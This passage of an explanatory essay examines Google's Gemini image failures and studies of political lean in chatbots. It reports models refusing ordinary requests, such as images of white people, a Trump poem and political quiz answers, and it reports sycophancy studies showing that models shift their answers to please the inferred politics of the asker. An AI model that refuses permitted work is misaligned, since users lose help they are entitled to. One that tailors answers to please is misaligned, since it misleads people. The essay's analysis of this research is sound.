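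Such corrections can be very crude. Baum and Villasenor found that DALL-E, which also expands requests behind the scenes, inserted the word "diverse" when they asked for "a group of rich people" but not when they asked for "rich people". They pointed out that a realistic street scene in Reykjavik should not have the same mix of people as one in Tokyo, which a fixed instruction cannot account for. Google's engineers could still have foreseen the problem. Kahn (2024), in *What Google’s ‘woke’ AI image controversy says about AI—and about Google*, thought they should have expected requests for historical scenes and called the oversight "a failure of human imagination".

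Google's account explains the refusals less well. A model that had become too cautious about race should have refused to draw a Black scientist as well as a white one. Kahn thought that Google had apparently told Gemini to refuse requests for images of only white people, but Raghavan wrote that the company never wanted to exclude any group. The hidden instructions could have settled the matter, but Google did not publish them, so the openness Frederick had called for would have been useful here.

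Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, rejected the political explanation in Fox Business' *Is the Gemini fallout a 'Bud Light moment' for Google?*. She was responding to the journalist Michael Shellenberger, not to Frederick. Shellenberger had compared Google's troubles to the boycott of Bud Light after its partnership with a transgender influencer, and had called Google "a tool of its woke workers". Melugin said Bud Light had made a marketing mistake, while Google had made "a product mistake", more like selling beer that had gone bad. She noted that rival products had produced bad results in the other direction, so poor quality control could explain Gemini's failure.

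The article gives no examples of those rivals, but DALL-E's 20 young white men fit her description. Her point is a good argument against the view that only ideology could produce images this bad, but it does not explain why Google's quality control failed. Critics of the company's culture offered an explanation for that failure.

### Did Google's culture let it through?

In March 2024 several former employees told The Free Press that politics was to blame. They claimed that the company discouraged hiring white men and that engineers had to state the "DEI impact" of even tiny software fixes (Block and Reingold, 2024, *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*). Shaun Maguire, a partner at Google's investment arm from 2016 to 2019, called Gemini "a symptom of a larger cultural phenomenon". David Kiferbaum, a business manager who left in 2023, described pressure to recruit minorities.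 Block and Reingold also noted that 88 percent of Google employees' political donations in 2020 went to Democrats.

This testimony supports the idea of an echo chamber better than it explains the images. Maguire had left more than four years before the launch, and he and Kiferbaum spoke mostly about hiring. Google's investment arm called Maguire's claims "baseless" and said it hired and promoted on merit. The most relevant witness was an unnamed former researcher at Google Brain, an AI research group, who said, much as Frederick does, that a model is "just a series of decisions that humans have made". But *Whistleblowers Expose Woke Google Culture* (The Patriot Post, 2024) reports that the same researcher traced those decisions to 2015, when Google Photos labeled pictures of Black people as gorillas, which alarmed executives and led the company to overcorrect. On this account, Google acted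 at least partly out of fear of another scandal, a motive a company could have whatever its staff's politics.

Solana offers more direct evidence. People close to the project told him that the Gemini team had received a warning about "overdiversification" before launch. If so, someone inside Google had noticed the fault, and the echo chamber was less complete than Frederick suggested. The warning still went unheeded, and nearly everyone Solana interviewed used the phrase "culture of fear", though not only about diversity policy. Employees were also afraid to challenge slow procedures or attract attention. Solana concluded that nobody was in charge, and that the company's politics were a symptom of this larger problem.

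Another insider, an unnamed former senior employee quoted in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, blamed haste. The source said that reviewers had judged the chatbot unsafe before its release and that managers launched it anyway because Google was losing to ChatGPT. The source described the new attitude as "We don't care about fairness anymore", which is nearly the opposite of the charge that Google cared about diversity too much. Google called this an inaccurate account from a single former employee. The story is about the chatbot's launch, not specifically the image feature, but it is consistent with Brin's admission about testing.

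Other companies' image tools made similar mistakes, which counts against explaining Gemini's failure by Google's culture alone. Albergotti (2024), in *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, gave Adobe's tool similar requests and got Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787, and Black Vikings. Adobe trains its tool on stock and licensed images, and Albergotti described Adobe as a more traditional company that was never a center of employee activism. Meta's tool drew Black popes and, for "a group of people in American colonial times", a group of Asian women, according to Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024).

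Frederick could answer that the whole industry shares the outlook she objects to, and "systemic" is broad enough to mean that. She could also point out that neither comparison reported refusals to draw white people, which were the more politically charged half of the complaint against Google. Gemini's written answers also help her case, because a tool that rewrites image requests cannot have produced the one comparing Musk with Hitler. Brin conceded that Google did not know why its model "leans left in many cases". He said other companies' models also gave answers that felt "far left", but checking that would take systematic testing.

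### One manager's posts

Krawczyk's posts are the weakest part of Frederick's case. The one with a known date was almost six years old when Gemini began drawing people. Both were about racism in America, not how software should depict people, and he would have written them even if Gemini had drawn the Founding Fathers correctly. Nothing published shows that he wrote the diversity instructions or decided how they should apply to history. Solana described thousands of people working on separate pieces of the system, rarely together. Adobe and Meta made similar mistakes without Krawczyk's involvement.

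The posts make it more plausible that a senior manager would approve of a strong push for diversity and be slow to see its absurd results. To show that his views caused the failure, Frederick would have needed evidence linking them to the product, such as a design decision he made or a warning he dismissed. His February 21 statement is better evidence than anything Ingraham put on screen because it is about the images. In it, he defended the aim of representing Google's users around the world and promised to fix the historical errors.

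## Do chatbots lean left, and does company training cause it?

Most researchers who have measured the politics of chatbots have found that they lean left, at least by American standards. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, counted a dozen papers from 2022 to 2025 that reached this conclusion and none that contradicted it. Estimates of its size vary a good deal with the test. There is fair evidence that fine-tuning adds to the lean, but very little evidence about whether anyone at the companies wanted that effect.

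### Why one screenshot proves little

In early 2023, ChatGPT refused to write a poem about Trump. Researchers at Brookings got the same refusal in mid-April, but when they tried again in early May, it wrote the poem. OpenAI may have changed the model in between, or this may have been ordinary variation between attempts, and a screenshot can't show which explanation is right.

Repeating a paired prompt many times helps show whether a difference in responses is due to chance. In an invented example, a tester asks a chatbot 100 times for a speech praising the Republican record on taxes and 100 times for the same speech about the Democrats, each time in a new conversation. The chatbot refuses 30 of the Republican requests and 10 of the Democratic ones. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 11 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

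If many users each tried both requests once, a chatbot with those refusal rates would refuse only the Republican speech for 27 percent of them (0.30 × 0.90) and only the Democratic speech for 7 percent (0.10 × 0.70). The other 66 percent would see no difference and so would miss a real bias. Users could also see bias where there is none. A chatbot that refused each request 20 percent of the time would still refuse only the Republican one for 16 percent of users (0.20 × 0.80). If a thousand people tried it, about 160 could post a screenshot that seemed to show bias against Republicans.

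Even a solid gap on taxes might be specific to that request, so a tester needs to try many topics. Counting refusals also misses any slant in the answers the chatbot does give.

### Rozado's four measures

Early studies relied heavily on questionnaires. In 2023 researchers at the University of East Anglia had ChatGPT impersonate political figures and compared the answers, and they reported a bias toward the Democrats, Brazil's Lula and Britain's Labour Party. But few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire. David Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, therefore combined questionnaires with three measures of what models write at length:

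- He collected 1,000 two-word phrases typical of Democrats in Congress, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 typical of Republicans, such as "balanced budget". He then measured which party's usage the models' writing resembled more.
- Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics. Another model, GPT-4o mini, labeled them left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- Each model wrote 15 passages about each of 290 politicians, judges and journalists, and GPT-4o mini scored the sentiment as negative, neutral or positive.
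- Each model took three political-orientation tests, ten times each.

The 20 chatbot models leaned left on all four measures. Every one wrote more like congressional Democrats than Republicans and gave mostly left-leaning policy advice. The phrase test has some outside support, since it also ranked 48 news outlets in much the same order as AllSides' ratings (a correlation of 0.80). But Rozado acknowledged that phrases like "affordable care" may be more common in ordinary English than "fiscal year", which would make ordinary writing score as Democratic. The two measures that relied on GPT-4o mini's judgments could also reflect any slant in that model.

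Rozado combined the four measures by converting each result into a distance from the average model, in units of the spread between models, and averaging the four distances. This makes the different scales comparable, but the resulting index ranks models against one another and doesn't measure how far any of them is from neutral. A small Google model, Gemma 1.1 2b, ranked as the least slanted, followed by an early version of Grok. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked as the most slanted, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was fourth most slanted.

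Rozado's comparison between stages of training matters most for Frederick's argument. The six base models he tested also leaned left on the first three measures, but more mildly than the chatbots, and they landed near the center on the questionnaires. Each had a less slanted combined score than the least slanted chatbot. This suggests that fine-tuning adds to the lean, since base models and chatbots should lean about equally if raw text alone produced it. Rozado also tested LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, two experimental models further trained on partisan text, and they landed closer to the extremes than any other model. Fine-tuning can therefore set a model's politics, and according to Rozado, it can do so fairly cheaply.

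Rozado cautioned that base models may only look more moderate, because they often ramble or ignore the question, and incoherent answers pull a score toward the middle. Even if the difference is real, companies may not have intended it. Human raters might apply the norms of the people around them or guess what their employer wants. Neuman and colleagues also compared base models with their fine-tuned versions and found that fine-tuning generally increased the liberal lean. Their result strengthens the case that fine-tuning contributes to the lean, though their tests face the same difficulty in questioning base models.

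### What readers of both parties see

Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth let the public, rather than researchers or their software, decide what counted as left-wing. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers, without naming the model, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 evaluations. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

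The Democrats' ratings are hard to dismiss as partisan grievance. Many of the questions, such as whether to keep the death penalty, were also about values, so people could agree on the facts and still disagree on the answer. Users rated an Alibaba model's answer to that question as left-leaning. It included the claim that abolition "promotes fairness" but didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Perception is still an imperfect measure, because readers can see an accurate answer as slanted, as Hall conceded. When the researchers prompted models to be neutral, users saw less bias and trusted the answers more, so at least part of the slant is easy to remove.

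The studies are much more consistent on the direction of the lean than on which company's models lean most. Rozado ranked Gemini 1.5 as the most slanted family and Grok as nearly the least. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) summarizes public ratings in which Gemini was the most neutral, OpenAI's models were the most slanted, and those of xAI, Grok's developer, were second. Neuman and colleagues found no measurable lean in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Differences between model versions explain some of this disagreement, but a critic who wants to accuse one company of bias can usually find a study that supports the charge.

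### Does the answer depend on who asks?

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, raised the more basic problem of sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to adapt their answers to what a user seems to want. They gave six models the same survey questions and changed only the stated identity of the person asking. On 500 questions that divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' 70 to 77 percent of the time. When they added "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", that share fell to between 14 and 43 percent.

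Calling the asker a progressive Democrat had much less effect, raising the share to between 85 and 93 percent. On the researchers' main measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. The asymmetry was smaller when the asker claimed to work at the Heritage Foundation or at the Center for American Progress, its liberal counterpart. The researchers' explanation is that the models answer an anonymous questionnaire as if an academic who expects liberal answers had written it. When asked which answer the anonymous asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 percent of the time.

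A model's report about its own reasoning is weak evidence, as Törnberg and Schimmel themselves noted, but the evidence for the large shift in the answers doesn't depend on such reports. The shift undermines the idea that chatbots have fixed left-wing convictions. Still, a conservative who never mentions politics gets the default answers, which lean left.

### The companies' own tests

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that questionnaires or single measures miss much of what matters, and each has built a test of its own. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defines bias by five kinds of behavior:

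- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, with five versions of a question for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral version on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". OpenAI used GPT-5 to grade its models' answers from 0 to 1, with 1 the most biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. All the models did well on neutral prompts and worse on charged ones, and charged liberal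 prompts reduced their objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's actual responses show signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all responses, including recipes and computer code, so it doesn't show how often political answers are biased. Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's other findings either. Brookings pointed out that the company gave no way to reproduce its test and few details about the prompts.

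The Media Research Center objected that OpenAI's definition was too narrow and that neutral questions still got slanted answers. Its project MRC Free Speech America had asked ChatGPT to answer in one word whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for the 2025 government shutdown, and then explain. ChatGPT named the Republicans, as it did for the 2013 shutdown, although the balance of power in Congress was different then. When the group asked who was responsible for the peace deal between Israel and Hamas, ChatGPT listed several others before Trump.

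These examples cast doubt on OpenAI's assurance about neutral prompts, but there are only a few. Demanding a one-word verdict also rules out a balanced reply, and the two shutdowns had different causes, so blaming the same party for both doesn't prove bias. The examples may also fall within OpenAI's definition of bias, since blaming one party for a shutdown looks like an opinion presented as the model's own, and playing down Trump's role looks like one-sided coverage. The group's stronger point is that OpenAI chose the definition, the prompts and the grader.

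Anthropic was more open about its method, publishing both the prompts and the grading instructions for *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The company ran 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics. The main score measures whether a model helps equally well with both sides of a pair, so three full paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models scored 95 and 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. The score does not show which side a model treated worse.

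One of the tested Claude models also did the grading. GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. The two models differed most over Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite but did not do what the user asked. A bigger problem for comparing companies is that Claude had hidden instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledged that such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

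By October 2026 Anthropic was reporting an even-handedness score of 99 percent for its Claude 5.5 models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from a machine-run site, describes a small outside check in which two of those models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs of mirrored prompts. That is a good result, but 36 pairs are too few to confirm a figure of 99 percent.

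### Grok and the newest results

Brookings repeated Rozado's 2024 questions soon after Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, giving seven chatbots two political quizzes to look for change over time. Among the mainstream chatbots, only Grok had clearly moved to the right, and the second quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal." Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer, while the other mainstream chatbots usually answered after one or two more prompts and still leaned left. Gab's Arya scored at the far right of both quizzes, but it changed its answer between attempts on 42.5 percent of the questions.

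*PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play conversations to score eight models on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, but its answers varied so much that the researchers could not distinguish its average from zero. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on real parliamentary motions and found left-leaning or centrist tendencies, along with a bias against right-conservative parties.

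A Swedish team reached a milder conclusion after having six models write 148,000 texts, including opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 issues from Sweden's 2026 election campaign. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that five of the models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. Sweden's middle is well to the left of America's on matters such as health care, so answers that seem centrist to Swedes could seem liberal to Americans.

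On October 21, 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races, three times per race, and told them not to hedge. According to *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of the 1,111 answers in which it chose a major-party candidate (97 percent), while Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (92 percent). Those percentages exclude refusals, which made up more than a fifth of each model's 1,437 answers.

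Convovo tested the models through the interface for software developers, and the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question. OpenAI told TechCrunch that the test did not reflect what ChatGPT users see, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). The models could search the web, and a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39 percent of Grok's answers. In a second test, the researchers turned off search and supplied the candidates' names and parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Some of Grok's apparent partisanship may therefore come from what it finds online, though the second test also changed the question.

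### Where might the lean come from?

Training text is the simplest explanation, but text alone can't explain why chatbots lean further left than base models do. Brookings noted that much of the text comes from Reddit, whose users lean left, and from Wikipedia, which conservatives often accuse of bias. Journalists and academics also lean left on average. But Rozado pointed out that news, scholarship and Wikipedia together make up only a small part of the training data in models whose makers disclose it, and he left open what causes the base models' mild lean.

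Human raters could cause the difference. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* reports that newer models refined with human feedback tended to reflect the views of liberal, better-educated and higher-income people. Neuman and colleagues argued that raters mostly follow guidelines from Western organizations and reward answers that avoid harm and judgmental language. Such raters can tilt a model left without thinking about politics, since conservatives give more moral weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and tradition.

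Companies' written rules clearly shape how chatbots behave, but the published rules are meant to produce political balance. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude on a list of traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Rules against offensive content may have a less balanced effect.

The effect of commercial caution is harder to separate from other causes. Neuman and colleagues thought companies favored the language of care and fairness because it was the least likely to provoke a backlash. If so, the lean should weaken once the backlash comes from the right. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicized its neutrality as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". Yet Brookings found that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had not moved right. The refusals by Gemini and Claude fit the caution explanation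 better, because declining to answer is the safest course when either side might object.

Finally, some of what critics call slant may come from trying to make models accurate. A model that learns to prefer reliable sources will often agree with scientific agencies and established newspapers, which puts it closer to Democrats on questions like climate change. This can't explain the whole lean, since Hall's raters also saw a left lean on questions that facts don't settle.

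The American Mind's *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"* (2023) combines several of these causes into the best case against deliberate indoctrination. John-Clark Levin wrote it for a conservative magazine but called himself a friendly critic of the right. He pointed to OpenAI's neutral guidelines and to the testers, most of whom were Kenyan contract workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour and were trying to stop the model from advocating genocide. His explanation of the lean resembles Semafor's guess about the Trump poem but covers conservative views in general. He argued that far-right extremists online mix slurs and threats with praise for Trump and links to mainstream conservative sites, while far-left extremists are more guarded in their language. A model that learns to avoid slurs then also becomes more cautious about the ordinary conservative views that often appear near them.

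The mechanism is plausible, but Levin's direct evidence for it is weak. He relied partly on ChatGPT's statement that Trump was "widely associated with hate speech", and a chatbot's explanation of its output can be wrong.

The best answer to Levin accepts his explanation of how the slant arose but disputes that it excuses OpenAI. Someone at the company decided what counted as toxic, how heavily to penalize it and how many harmless conservative answers to lose as a result. The Kenyan testers' politics don't matter if they were applying the company's guidelines. Levin also reported that OpenAI began modifying ChatGPT within a month of its release and had made it much more balanced by June 2023. If a company can reduce a slant that quickly, leaving one in place after complaints is partly a choice, though it isn't proof that its staff wanted a left-wing chatbot.

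### Which findings support Frederick?

The clearest support for Frederick's claim that makers' values enter the product comes from cases where someone announced an aim and the model changed. In July 2025 Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilization was misinformation. Musk called the response "idiotic" and promised to fix it by morning, and the next day's version named low birth rates instead. Arya and RightwingGPT also show that makers can change a model's politics, and Anthropic has written a list of the traits it wants its model to have. Grok, Arya and RightwingGPT moved to the right and Anthropic was aiming for the middle, so none of these examples involves a company trying to push a chatbot to the left.

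Convovo's result gives her more limited support. Two large American companies presumably trained their models on much of the same internet, yet the models recommended opposite parties, so the companies' choices probably account for much of the difference. Those choices could include fine-tuning and which sources a search tool favors.

The comparisons of base and fine-tuned models are weaker evidence for her view. They suggest that part of the lean arises during fine-tuning, but they can't show whether it comes from an engineer's politics, a rater's habits or a rule against slurs. The public's ratings, the quizzes and the parliamentary votes show only that a lean exists. The results would look the same whether Google's and OpenAI's employees had wanted the lean, failed to notice it or tried unsuccessfully to remove it.
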